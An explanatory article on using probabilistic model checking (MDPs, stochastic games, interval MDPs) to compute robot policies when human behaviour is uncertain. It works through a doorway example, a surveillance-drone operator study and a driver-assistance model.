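# Computing robot policies with probabilistic model checking when human behaviour is uncertain

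## What the task is and what a probabilistic model checker computes

Probabilistic model checking is an automatic method for calculating, from a mathematical model of a system, how likely the system is to meet a stated requirement. The software that does this is called a probabilistic model checker. Computer scientists developed the method to check programs and communication protocols that make random choices. Roboticists now also use it to work out how a robot should act when it is uncertain what will happen next, for example because people are moving around the robot.

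A robot has to get through a doorway where a person may step in. It can go now and risk getting in the person's way, or wait and lose time. Whoever is responsible for the robot wants the software to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing the robot's action in each situation, and the probability that a robot following this policy gets through without trouble before its time runs out. Without that probability, it is hard to decide whether "wait a moment, then go" is safe enough for a hospital corridor, or how long the robot should wait.

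Such a number is reliable only in a limited sense. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) points out that provable guarantees apply to the model and not to the actual system. If people in the model leave the doorway sooner than real people do, the robot will get in their way more often than calculated, even if the arithmetic is correct. The number's reliability therefore depends a good deal on the human model, the part of the mathematics that describes what the person may do and how likely it is.

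### States, actions and choices

A state is a description of everything in the situation that matters for what happens next. Four states are enough for a simple doorway: the person is near, the person has left, the robot has passed, the robot has failed. An action is something the robot can do in a state, here "go" or "wait". The rest of the model is a handful of probabilities:

- If the person is still near, "go" fails with probability 0.2 and succeeds with probability 0.8.
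- If the person has left, "go" never fails.
- "Wait" costs one step, after which a person who was near has left with probability 0.5. A person who has left does not come back.

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), in which one decision-maker picks actions and chance determines the outcomes. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, and a function that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. Labels such as "goal" or "hazard" mark the states used in the requirement.

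A policy, also called a strategy or scheduler, determines how the robot chooses between actions. Fixing a policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a model in which fixed probabilities alone determine each next step. In the doorway example, the robot passes with probability 0.8 under the policy "go at once" and with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 under "wait once, then go". A policy may depend only on the current state or also on what has happened so far, and it may choose between actions at random.

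Computer scientists use "nondeterminism" for any choice to which a model assigns no probability. One example is the robot's choice between going and waiting, which the policy settles. But Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that modellers also use nondeterminism for behaviour they only partly know. Such behaviour is an open choice, meaning that the robot does not control it, nobody has a probability for it, and a guarantee must hold whatever happens. Whether a person steps back or stands still could be an open choice if no one has watched people at this door.

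A stochastic game is like an MDP, except that each state belongs to one of two players, who picks the action there. In work on robots and people, the robot is one player, and the other represents whatever the model leaves unspecified about the person's behaviour. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2016), a study of a robot and a person on a sidewalk, treats the three kinds of model as one family, in which a stochastic game has two players, an MDP has one and a Markov chain has none.

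Modellers must choose carefully what a state includes, because the number of states grows quickly. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model leaves out the number of players and the contents of the basket, since neither affects who wins. With two kinds of fruit, two pieces of each and a raven two steps away, it has 90 states. The full game, with four trees of four pieces each, has around 22,500. A robot's model grows in the same way with each extra person or object whose position it must record.

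### Writing down the requirement

The specification states the required behaviour in a temporal logic, which is a formal language for describing what happens over time. Most specifications use only a few operators. `F goal` means that the goal is eventually reached, and `F≤10 goal` means that it is reached within ten steps. `G ¬hazard` means that the hazard never occurs. `¬hazard U goal` means that the goal is eventually reached and the hazard does not occur before then.

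PCTL, probabilistic computation tree logic, attaches a probability to a statement like these. For the doorway one might write

`P≥0.9 [ F≤2 passed ]`

which reads "the probability of passing within two steps is at least 0.9". The probability of entering a given set of states, ever or within a number of steps, is a reachability probability, and many requirements on robots come down to one. Instead of fixing a threshold, a user can also ask for the best value: `Pmax=? [ ¬hazard U goal ]` stands for the highest probability, over all policies, of reaching the goal while avoiding the hazard. Similar formulas cover expected costs, such as the average number of steps or the energy used.

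Linear temporal logic (LTL) allows longer statements about a whole course of events, using nested operators. *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a survey of applications (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), gives the example of a robot that should inspect three sensors in any order while avoiding some place X. This is written `(F sensor1) ∧ (F sensor2) ∧ (F sensor3) ∧ (G ¬X)`, where ∧ means "and". A policy for such a task needs memory, since the right move depends on which sensors the robot has already visited.

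It is easy to write a formula that differs slightly from what one meant. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Strategy Synthesis for Robot Navigation* (Parker, 2015), a set of slides, paraphrases `¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ (F zone4))` as patrolling zone 1 and then zone 4 without passing through zone 3. But the formula keeps the robot out of zone 3 only until it reaches zone 1, so the robot may pass through zone 3 on the way to zone 4. The formula `¬zone3 U (zone1 ∧ (¬zone3 U zone4))` would rule that out. A model checker uses the formula as written, so a mistake like this carries over into the robot's behaviour.

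A specification can be used for verification or synthesis. Verification checks whether every possible behaviour of the model satisfies the specification, while synthesis searches for a policy under which the model satisfies it. Take `P≤0.1 [ F failed ]`, which means "the probability of failing is at most 0.1". In the doorway example, verification gives the answer no, because a robot that goes at once fails with probability 0.2. Synthesis gives the answer yes, but one of the policies that qualify is to wait for ever, since a robot that never moves never fails. Synthesis guarantees only what the specification states, so the specification has to require getting through the door as well as avoiding failure.

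Verifying a property and synthesising a policy require nearly the same computation. To verify that a probability is at least 0.9 under all policies, the software computes the minimum probability over policies and compares it with 0.9. To find one policy that achieves 0.9, it computes the maximum and keeps the policy that attains it. In a stochastic game, the software combines the two problems by looking for a robot policy that satisfies the specification against every policy of the other player.

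### Value iteration on the doorway

Value iteration computes the best probability or cost for each state by updating the values repeatedly. With a deadline, it works backwards from the moment time runs out.

Write V(k, s) for the best probability of passing when the robot is in state s and has k steps left. With no steps left there is nothing more to do, so the value is 1 if the robot has already passed and 0 otherwise. For every larger k, the rule is to look at each available action, average the values of the states it may lead to, and keep the largest result:

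V(k, s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(k − 1, s′)

If the person has left, the robot goes and is certain to pass, so V(k, left) = 1 whenever at least one step remains. The state where the person is near is less straightforward.

| Steps left | Value of "go" | Value of "wait" | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0 | 0.8, go |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 | 0.9, wait |
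| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 | 0.95, wait |

With one step left, waiting is useless because the robot would have no time to go afterwards. With two steps left, waiting is equally likely to lead to a clear doorway (value 1) or to the situation in the row above (value 0.8). With three steps left, the same calculation uses 0.9 in place of 0.8. Each further step halves the remaining risk, so the best probability with k steps left is 1 − 0.2 × 0.5^(k−1). A designer who wants a probability of at least 0.99 has to allow six steps.

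The table also contains the policy. While the person is near, the robot waits if it has two or more steps left and goes if it has only one. If the person leaves earlier, the robot goes immediately. The best action in the same state therefore depends on how many steps are left. Kwiatkowska and Parker give a slightly more complex example, in which a robot moves on a three-by-two grid with two goal squares. Its highest probability of reaching either goal is 0.8 within one step, 0.96 within two and 0.99 within three. From one square, the robot should head east if it has two steps left, which gets it to a goal with probability 0.9, but west if it has only one, because the eastern route would take too long.

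If there is no deadline, the best policy at the doorway is to wait until the person has left and then go. It succeeds with probability 1, since in this model everybody leaves sooner or later. Value iteration produces the estimates 0.8, 0.9, 0.95, 0.975 and so on, which approach 1 but never reach it. The software therefore has to stop at an approximate value, which can cause errors. Two alternatives are policy iteration, which improves a complete policy round by round, and linear programming, which solves for all the values at once. However, most entrants in tool competitions rely on variants of value iteration, according to *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026).

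In a game, the value is the maximum over actions in the robot's states and the minimum over actions in the opponent's states, according to course slides from the makers of PRISM, a widely used model checker. Suppose the designer has no figures on how long people stand in this doorway, so the model leaves open whether the person stays or leaves at each step. With two steps left, going is worth 0.8 and waiting is worth the smaller of 1 and 0.8, so the value is 0.8. It stays at 0.8 however much time the robot has, because the guarantee has to cover a person who never moves. With the probability fixed at 0.5, the three-step value was 0.95. In an intermediate case, the designer knows only a range for that probability.

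Designers usually care about time as well as success, and then there may be no single best policy. A Pareto curve is the set of achievable combinations of two or more objectives where improving one worsens another. Without a deadline, going at once gives a success probability of 0.8 in one step. Waiting once and then going gives 0.9 in two steps, and waiting until the person has left gives 1 in three steps on average. These points lie on a straight line, so each extra step of expected time adds 0.1 to the success probability. A robot can also reach the points in between by choosing at random. If it tosses a fair coin to decide between going at once and waiting once, it succeeds with probability 0.85 in an average of 1.5 steps. The designer decides whether a higher chance of success is worth the extra time.

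### Tools and history

A model with four states can be solved by hand. For a model with thousands or millions of states, the user writes a compact description in a modelling language or in Python, and the software expands it into the full set of states and transitions. The software then simplifies the model and solves the equations, typically with updates like those in the table. Volk and colleagues describe a further step in which the tool returns diagnostic information, including the optimal policy, and the user often revises the model in response. Hensel, Junges and colleagues (2020), in *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm*, list three outcomes of model checking in general: the property holds, the property fails, or the computer runs out of time or memory before finding an answer.

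The earliest algorithms for probabilistic model checking date from the 1980s. In their 2025 survey, Kwiatkowska and colleagues trace them to the difficulty of proving randomised algorithms correct, especially when several processes run at once. A typical case is Ted Herman's protocol for a ring of identical computers, some of which hold a token. The computers must reach a state with exactly one token. No deterministic procedure can achieve this, but by tossing coins they reach it with probability 1. In 2005 Annabelle McIver and Carroll Morgan conjectured which starting arrangements take longest on average and supported the conjecture with probabilistic model checking, but it took others more than ten years to prove it.

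Work on PRISM began in Birmingham in 1998, and the first public release followed in 2001 (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2024), in *PRISM*). Its developers added PRISM-games, an extension for stochastic games, in 2013. Storm, the other main tool in this line of work, was released as open source in 2017 after five years of development. Both are still in active use and development. The download page of PRISM (2026) offers version 4.11 of October 2026, which fixes and extends the generation of optimal policies, and Storm (2026) reached version 1.14.0 in August.

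For a long time, people used probabilistic model checkers mostly for verification. Kwiatkowska and Parker remarked in 2013 that synthesis had received less attention, even though it is solved in essentially the same way. By September 2025, Kwiatkowska and colleagues saw a clear trend towards synthesis, most apparent in robotics. This is partly because researchers in planning and reinforcement learning already used MDPs, so they could share models with the model-checking community. Robots have used some of the resulting policies outside the laboratory. The survey mentions a project with mobile robots in offices and care homes, whose control software reran the model checker whenever the map of the building changed. In a sea trial of underwater vehicles that collect data from sensors, policies from a planner built on probabilistic model checking did better than existing hand-designed ones.

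The survey treats modelling human behaviour as a separate application area, with examples that include patients with insulin pumps and pharmacy staff. Robotics combines this modelling with policy synthesis, because computing what a robot should do near people requires a model of those people.

"Multitasking" has two senses in this work. In Parker's slides, the robot has several tasks. It moves between numbered points in a building and starts with the task of visiting points 3 and 18 in any order. On the way it receives further tasks, such as visiting point 9 and then point 14, and the software computes a new policy that covers all unfinished tasks. These tasks are part of the specification, which the policy has to fulfil. In the sidewalk study by Junges and colleagues, the person multitasks by following the path, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter on the same walk. These tasks are part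 of the human model, where their relative importance to the person helps determine how likely each next movement is.

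## Choosing between assigned probabilities and open choices for the person

For each decision a person may take, the modeller must either assign probabilities to the options or leave the choice open. This can change both the robot's policy and the value computed for it. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*, Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) modelled the operator of a surveillance drone both ways. The drone does most of its own piloting, while the operator steers the camera, judges the pictures and, at some places, chooses the next road.

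The drone flies over a road network with six waypoints to photograph (w1 to w6) and nine points on the roads between them (r1 to r9). Parts of the map are restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone. Waypoints w2, w5 and w6 are checkpoints, where the operator may pick the road. A flight from one point to the next takes 60 time units. If a picture is poor, the drone loiters over the waypoint for another 10 units while the operator tries again.

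### Every decision with a probability

The first version is an MDP in which only the drone has choices and the operator's behaviour is entirely probabilistic. For each picture, the operator's workload is low or high with probability 0.5 each. Each workload level has its own probability of a good picture, which is no higher under high workload than under low. Both probabilities are higher for a more skilled operator. The model also counts the pictures the operator has handled. Once the count reaches a threshold T, the operator is fatigued and both probabilities are multiplied by a factor f. With f = 0.7, a probability of 0.9 falls to 0.63. After a good picture at a checkpoint, the model draws the next road from a fixed distribution.

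Each of these rules takes only a line or two of code. PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, a web page with the models from the study, has a line for a tired operator with a low workload. It ends like this:

`k>COUNTER -> accu_load1*fd:(s'=1) + (1-accu_load1*fd):(s'=2)`

The part before the arrow requires that the workload is low, that the operator has not yet judged the picture, and that the count `k` has passed the threshold. The part after the arrow gives the outcomes and their probabilities. The picture is good (`s'=1`) with probability accuracy times discount, and otherwise bad (`s'=2`). Rules of this kind, together with the drone's 63 possible positions, produce a model with about 60,000 states.

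In this version, the modeller has to assign probabilities to the operator's choice of road. If the modeller left that choice open, the software would treat it as part of the drone's policy and select whichever road best suited the mission. The computed time would then be right only if the operator always made that same choice.

For a mission that starts at w1 and must cover w1, w2 and w6, the query for the shortest average time is `R{"time"}min=? [ F w1&w2&w6 ]`. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, the fastest policy takes about 400 time units and enters restricted zones 0.75 times on average. A policy that never enters them needs at least 1,040 units. The operator can pick a combination of time and risk from the Pareto curve between these two policies and get the policy that achieves it.

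Feng and colleagues also varied the operator's characteristics to see how far the curve moved. Fatigue had a modest effect, accuracy a larger one, and the operator's habits in choosing roads the largest. Simple arithmetic makes this order plausible. With accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, a picture succeeds with probability 0.85 on average, so the drone loiters for less than 2 units at each waypoint. Fatigue with f = 0.7 raises this to about 7 units, and accuracies of 0.2 and 0.1 raise it to 57. A single wrong turn adds at least two flights, or 120 units. The result therefore depends most on the route probabilities, which are also hard to determine because they vary with the map, the mission and the person.

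If the probabilities are known, the software can tailor a policy to one operator. Feng and colleagues compared two operators on the same three-waypoint mission, this time minimising fuel, with each flight using one unit. The first operator avoids restricted zones and always picks r5 at w2 and r2 at w6. The best policy sends the drone to w6 first, then back the way it came and on to w2, using 8 units of fuel. The second operator always picks r7 at w2 and r3 at w6. The best policy then sends the drone to w2 first and on to w6 through a restricted zone, using 5 units.

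The faster route is unsuitable for the cautious operator, who would send the drone from w2 down r5 towards w5, another checkpoint. If the operator picks evenly among the three exits at w5, as in the published code, the trip takes 11 units on average. Each policy is optimal only because the software is given that operator's behaviour in advance.

### The same operator with open choices

Feng and colleagues give two reasons for dropping the route probabilities. Designers may find it difficult to obtain such a distribution or to make operators follow it. Operators may also redirect the drone for reasons outside the model, and past frequencies are a poor guide to those decisions. The second version is therefore a stochastic game between the drone and the operator, which leaves open the operator's choice of road at a checkpoint and the angle from which the drone approaches or leaves a waypoint.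 Workload, accuracy and fatigue keep their probabilities. One fatigue line in the published game code appears to contain an error.

The query for the game starts with `<<p1>>`, where player 1 is the drone. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their survey of autonomy that the players inside the brackets must be able to ensure the result whatever the others do. A query can also start with the human's name, to find what the human can ensure however the robot behaves.

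The designer must plan for the worst case when they are unable or unwilling to restrict what the operator does, even if no one believes the operator is hostile. Feng and colleagues point out that a completely free operator could send the drone round the loop w2, w6, w5 for ever, so that it never covers all six waypoints. The operator can block the three-waypoint mission just as easily. If the drone reaches w6 first, always picking r3 at w6 and w5 keeps it away from w2. If it reaches w2 first, picking r5 at w2 and r4 at w5 keeps it away from w6. No policy can guarantee that the drone will finish either mission.

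To rule this out, the study adds a delegation probability, the probability that the operator hands the choice of road to the drone at a checkpoint. The code for it is short:

`del : (q'=0) + (1-del) : (q'=1)`

The drone chooses the road with probability `del`. Otherwise the operator chooses, and can pick any road. This assumes less about the operator than a full probability distribution over roads would. Feng and colleagues argue that `del` is also easier to measure, because it does not depend on a particular map. One could estimate it by counting how often an operator delegated during training or on past missions.

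The road map shows how one number prevents endless blocking. Write p for the delegation probability and ignore loitering. The drone needs two flights to get from w1 to w2. If it may then choose, it takes r7 and reaches w6 in three more. If the operator sends it down the wrong road instead, it can turn round and be back at w2 after two flights, where it has another chance p of being allowed to choose. On average this happens (1 − p)/p times before the operator delegates. The expected number of flights is

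2 + 3 + 2 × (1 − p)/p = 3 + 2/p

At 60 units per flight, that gives 300 units for p = 1, 420 for p = 0.5 and 480 for p = 0.4. Feng and colleagues plot times in the same range, between 300 and 500 units, for delegation probabilities from 0.4 to 1.

As p approaches 0, the formula grows without limit, but Feng and colleagues report a finite time of about 3,500 units for an operator who delegates nothing. The time rises because the policy now has to allow for the least helpful road at every checkpoint. By the blocking argument, the time should be infinite, and they do not explain why it isn't, so the figure is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

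*Flip-Team* (2026), a paper on shared-control games in which a human and an autonomous agent take over from each other, similarly uses a single probability that a human's attempt to override the agent succeeds. In both models the probability concerns who is in control, which is often easier to estimate than what the person will do with that control.

### Restricting the choice without fixing it

A designer who knows something about the operator's habits, but not a precise distribution, can use what Feng and colleagues call an admissible operating region, the set of probability distributions the designer allows for at one checkpoint. With three exits X, Y and Z, each distribution is a point in a triangle whose corners are "always X", "always Y" and "always Z". The MDP allows a single point, and the unrestricted game allows the whole triangle. A region in between might be a smaller triangle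 whose corners come from data on operators' behaviour.

Suppose X is the road the mission needs, and three operators choose X, Y and Z with these (invented) probabilities:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Operator 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Operator 3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

In the game, the second player may now pick any row at each visit, or choose between rows at random, but may not go outside them. X therefore has a probability of at least 0.3 every time. If the drone comes back whenever it gets the wrong road, it needs at most 3.3 visits on average. Averaging the three rows would give X a probability of 0.4 and an average of 2.5 visits, which is too optimistic for two of the three operators. With no restriction on the second player, the worst case is that X never comes up.

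A larger region gives a weaker guarantee that covers more people. If the real operator stays inside the region, and the rest of the model is right, the drone will do at least as well as the computed value. The region can describe one person whose habits change from visit to visit or a group of people with different habits. Interval MDPs similarly give each probability a range. He and Parker (2026) regard exact probabilities as an unrealistic requirement in many settings, so in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* they recently extended such ranges to games in which the players move at the same time.

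The study also proposes a way to decide where more data would help. The designer analyses the game to find the corner of a region that limits performance most, studies how operators behave at that checkpoint, and replaces the corner with something better supported. The designer can repeat these steps until mission performance is satisfactory. This is a sensible way to spend a limited research budget, but the designer also needs to check against the data that the region is large enough to cover operators' behaviour, because satisfactory performance shows only that it is small enough for the mission.

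### Where the numbers come from

Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators, and they call their parameter values fictional. They chose the values to agree with trends in human-factors research, which has found that errors increase with stress and decrease with proficiency, and that people watching for rare signals miss more of them as time goes on. One study they cite found that response rates started to fall after as little as three minutes and levelled off at 70 to 80 per cent of the initial rate. The discount f = 0.7, which they use in most of their examples, is at the lower end of that range.

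Trends of this kind support the model's qualitative assumptions, such as tired operators taking longer, but not figures such as 400 time units or 0.75 zone visits for any real operator. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this, since their aim was to demonstrate the method. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) later adapted the drone model to test a different synthesis technique. *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols* (Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) is a better example of a model based on observations of people. Its game includes an attacker who feeds a drone false position data and an operator who checks the drone's location from time to time. Elfar, Zhu and colleagues ran experiments with people to identify how operators carry out these checks.

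When there is too little recorded behaviour to estimate probabilities, modellers can sometimes derive them from expert estimates. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe an analysis of pharmacy procedures in which experts estimated the working conditions and mental demands. A method for assessing human reliability converted these estimates into error rates, which were used as the probabilities in a Markov chain.

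A more ambitious approach bases the human model on a theory of how the mind works. ACT-R (Adaptive Control of Thought-Rational) is a cognitive architecture, a general framework for simulating human perception, memory and action, including limits such as forgetting. *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture* (Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska, 2019) starts from an existing ACT-R model of a motorway driver, who repeatedly steers and adjusts speed, checks where other cars are, and decides whether to change lane.

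The original model is continuous, so a model checker cannot use it directly. Eiras and colleagues calculated the steering and acceleration in advance, stored the results in tables, and represented a whole lane change as one transition. They also made the decision to change lane probabilistic. For a driver in the right-hand lane behind a slower car, the probability of moving out is e^(−αt), where t is the time gap to the car ahead and α is a parameter. If α were 0.5, the probability would be 0.37 at a gap of two seconds and 0.14 at four. Random error in the driver's estimate of the distance adds uncertainty. The result is a Markov chain because the driver model has no open choices.

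Adding an assistance system turns the chain into an MDP. The system can advise the driver to change lane, stay in lane or slow down, and it can make small corrections to the steering and acceleration. The driver's compliance with advice is represented by a number γ between 0 and 1. If the driver would have changed lane anyway with probability p, advice to change lane raises this to γ + (1 − γ)p. For example, p = 0.3 and γ = 0.5 give 0.65. Much like the delegation probability in the drone study, γ is a single number for how far the person goes along with the machine.

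In one scenario, the driver approaches at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15. The model gives a crash probability of 0.489 without assistance and 0.242 with the best policy. The improvement is large, but the unassisted figure is hard to believe as a description of real traffic, because the driver has five seconds before the gap closes and surely far fewer than half of drivers would crash. Eiras and colleagues left validating their results and assumptions against data to future work.

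The quality of the underlying theory is not enough to decide whether to assign probabilities or leave the person's choices open. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, lists ACT-R among the most extensively validated architectures for driving and reports that cognitive architectures can predict specific errors caused by overload or inattention. But when Eiras and colleagues built a finite model, they added their own lane-change probabilities, error distribution and compliance parameter, which tests of the original driver model do not cover.

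### What speaks for each choice

Assigned probabilities suit behaviour that has a stable frequency and does not depend on reasons outside the model. Misjudging a picture when tired is a fairly good example. With such probabilities, the software can find policies that exploit a person's habits, and the averages are informative if the habits are real. The drone's operator could use a Pareto curve to decide how much risk to accept for a faster mission. A worst-case analysis that lets every picture fail for ever would give no useful result.

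Probabilities averaged over several people may describe none of them. Suppose half the operators always pick r7 at w2 and the other half always pick r5. An MDP with a probability of 0.5 for each road makes a new draw at every visit, so a drone that keeps returning to w2 gets r7 after two visits on average. With an operator from the second group, the drone never gets r7. A game covers this case because the second player may make the same choice every time.

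Open choices suit decisions for which no one has reliable frequencies, or which the person may make for reasons the model leaves out. *Stochastic Games for Interactive Manipulation Domains* (2024), on robots that handle objects alongside people, gives this as the main advantage of games. Games make fewer assumptions than other models, though they are not necessarily more accurate.

Leaving the person's choices open makes the robot more cautious, and sometimes no policy meets the specification. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, by Li, Sadigh and colleagues, addresses this problem for driver assistance, in a setting without probabilities. If nothing restricts the surroundings, including the other cars, there may be no fully automatic controller that meets the specification. The system therefore calls on the driver, who may react to the traffic in any way. The guarantee still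 depends on an assumption about timing. The system must warn the driver at least T steps before an unsafe state, where T is the driver's assumed response time, and the guarantee no longer holds if the driver takes longer.

Leaving a choice open still assumes that the person will pick one of the options listed in the model, and someone has to decide what those options are. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (2025) treats human actions as uncontrollable but takes the possible actions from a model learned from behaviour, so its guarantee holds only for a person who acts as that model allows. In the drone game, the operator can choose freely between roads, but the model does not cover an operator who orders the drone to land.

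A designer can also compute the result both ways before collecting any data. For the doorway with three steps left, the results were 0.95 with an assigned probability and 0.8 with an open choice. The designer needs to measure how long people stand in doorways if the application requires 0.9, but not if 0.8 is enough.

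## Using ranges of probabilities and hidden traits

A designer who has watched a few dozen people in a doorway knows something about how long they stay, but not enough to insist on 0.5. An interval MDP can express this partial knowledge. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP but gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. The actual probabilities may lie anywhere in those ranges, as long as the ones for the same state and action add up to 1. PRISM's *Autonomous drone*, a tutorial on these models, contains this example:

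`[a] x=0 -> [0.8,0.9]:(x'=0) + [0.1,0.2]:(x'=1);`

If x is 0, action `a` leaves it at 0 with a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and otherwise changes it to 1.

At the doorway, suppose the designer can only say that the probability of the person stepping in, so far 0.2, is between 0.1 and 0.4, and that the probability of leaving, so far 0.5, is between 0.2 and 0.6. With two steps left, the chances of passing are:

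| Person's behaviour | Go at once | Wait once, then go |
|---|---|---|
| Worst values in the ranges | 0.6 | 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68 |
| Exact values | 0.8 | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9 |
| Best values in the ranges | 0.9 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96 |
| Wholly free | 0 | 0 |

If the robot waits once, it can guarantee a probability of at least 0.68, and the probability can be as high as 0.96. If the person's behaviour is completely unrestricted, they can stay in the doorway and step in every time, so the guaranteed probability drops to 0. The earlier doorway game still had a value of 0.8 because the person could choose only whether to leave.

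### Robust value iteration

The computation is the same as before, with one extra step. For each action, the software looks for the distribution within the ranges that is worst for the robot, and then picks the action whose worst case is best:

V(k, s) = max over actions a of min over p in U(s, a) of Σ p(s′) × V(k − 1, s′)

Here the uncertainty set U(s, a) contains all the distributions the model allows for action a in state s. A policy that attains the maximum is a robust policy.

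With ranges, the worst distribution is easy to find. Suppose that waiting has three possible outcomes: the person leaves (value 1, range 0.2 to 0.6), stays (value 0.6, range 0.3 to 0.7) or blocks the door permanently (value 0, range 0.05 to 0.2). The software starts with the three lower limits, which add up to 0.55, and assigns the remaining 0.45 to the worst outcomes first. It adds 0.15 to blocking, which reaches its limit of 0.2, and the other 0.3 to staying, which reaches 0.6. Leaving remains at 0.2. The worst-case value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56.

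In the two-outcome doorway, the guaranteed probability of success with k steps left is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8^(k−1). Guaranteeing 0.99 therefore requires 18 steps, whereas six were enough with exact probabilities.

Wolff, Topcu and Murray, in *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications*, use this approach for requirements in temporal logic. They combine the MDP with an automaton that tracks how much of the specification the robot has fulfilled, and maximise the worst-case probability of fulfilling all of it. According to the 2012 conference version, this takes longer than the ordinary computation by a factor that grows with log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Reducing the error from 0.01 to 0.0001 only roughly doubles this factor.

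Wider ranges can also change which policy is best. In the PRISM tutorial, a drone crosses a grid of five by six squares in gusty wind and can either fly directly past some obstacles or make a detour. The wind can disturb a move in three ways, each with a probability of about 0.1, but the drone's designer knows less about the wind further to the right, where the detour leads. If the uncertainty grows by 0.02 with each column, each disturbance has a probability between 0.08 and 0.12 in the first column and between 0.02 and 0.18 in the fourth. The lowest probability that the intended move succeeds is then 0.64 in the first column and 0.46 in the fourth. One of the tutorial's exercises is to find the level of uncertainty at which the direct route becomes the better choice.

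### Sets with other shapes

Ranges limit each probability separately, so they can allow combinations that the data make unlikely. With three exits, for example, the worst case may have one exit's probability at its lower limit while another's is at its upper limit. Modellers can avoid this by using other convex sets of distributions, such as the admissible operating region in the surveillance drone study. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members.

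In 2013, Puggelli, Li and colleagues, in *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties*, extended model checking to several kinds of convex set. One is the likelihood region, which contains the distributions that fit the observed frequencies well enough. If h(s′) is the observed frequency of outcome s′, a distribution f belongs to the region when

Σ h(s′) × log f(s′) ≥ β

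A lower β admits more distributions. The region excludes distributions in which several probabilities are extreme at once, so it usually gives less cautious results than the ranges that enclose it. This matters only with three or more outcomes, because with two, as in the doorway, every convex set is a range.

An older method replaced each uncertainty set by its extreme points and treated each point as a separate choice, but the number of points can grow exponentially. Puggelli and colleagues instead rewrote all the worst cases as one convex optimisation problem, which can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model. For requirements with a deadline, the time also grows with the number of steps. On a model with about 1.3 million states and transitions, their program took 1,341 seconds, while PRISM took 2,047 seconds on the same model without uncertainty. On a model with 14 million,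 their program exceeded its one-hour limit, while PRISM finished in 1,860 seconds.

Puggelli and colleagues take their examples from computer networks, but the results show how small errors can add up. In one protocol, several computers toss coins until they agree. With fair coins, a longer procedure raises the minimum probability of agreeing on a particular value towards 0.5. If one computer's coin may deviate from fairness by 1 per cent, that minimum soon starts to fall as the procedure gets longer. The researchers suggest that this happens because a faulty computer has more opportunities to interfere in a longer run. A robot that deals with the same person for an hour could face a similar problem, even if its model of that person is nearly right at each step.

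### Independent worst cases

These methods usually assume rectangularity, which means that the worst case in one state and action does not depend on the worst case in another. This assumption lets the software minimise separately at each step, but the resulting worst case can combine behaviours that never occur together.

Suppose only two kinds of people use the doorway. Slow people leave with probability 0.2 and step in with probability 0.1, because they are busy talking. Hurried people leave with probability 0.6 and step in with probability 0.4. If the robot waits once and then goes, it passes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.92 for slow people and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 for hurried people. The interval MDP's guarantee is correct but still only 0.68, because it combines the slow people's 0.2 probability of leaving with the hurried people's 0.4 probability of stepping in, and neither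 kind of person has both.

A parametric model can represent the connection by letting several probabilities depend on one unknown number. In *Compositional Reasoning for Probabilistic Automata with Uncertainty*, Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2026) point out that a single choice then fixes all the probabilities before the system starts. This better describes a person with stable habits, but it makes verification significantly harder.

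The designer must also decide whether the probabilities may change during a run. Slides from PRISM call uncertainty static if the probabilities are unknown but fixed, and dynamic if they may differ at every visit to a state. For reaching a goal without a deadline, Puggelli and colleagues proved that the worst case can use the same distribution at every visit. Allowing a person's habits to vary therefore does not make the worst-case result any worse. The distinction does matter when checking parts of a system separately. Mertens and colleagues found rules for doing so when the worst-case probabilities may depend on what has happened so far, but showed that these rules do not carry over directly when the probabilities must be fixed in advance.

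Puggelli and colleagues require each transition to be either impossible under every distribution in the set or possible under all of them, which has large consequences for models of people. In practice, the lower limit on the probability that a person leaves must be above zero. If that limit is 0.0001 and there is no deadline, the robot can guarantee success with probability 1, because everyone leaves eventually, although the wait may average 10,000 steps. If the limit is 0, a person may stay for ever, and the guaranteed probability of success falls to 0.6. No realistic amount of observation can distinguish these two limits, so the result is meaningful only with a deadline.

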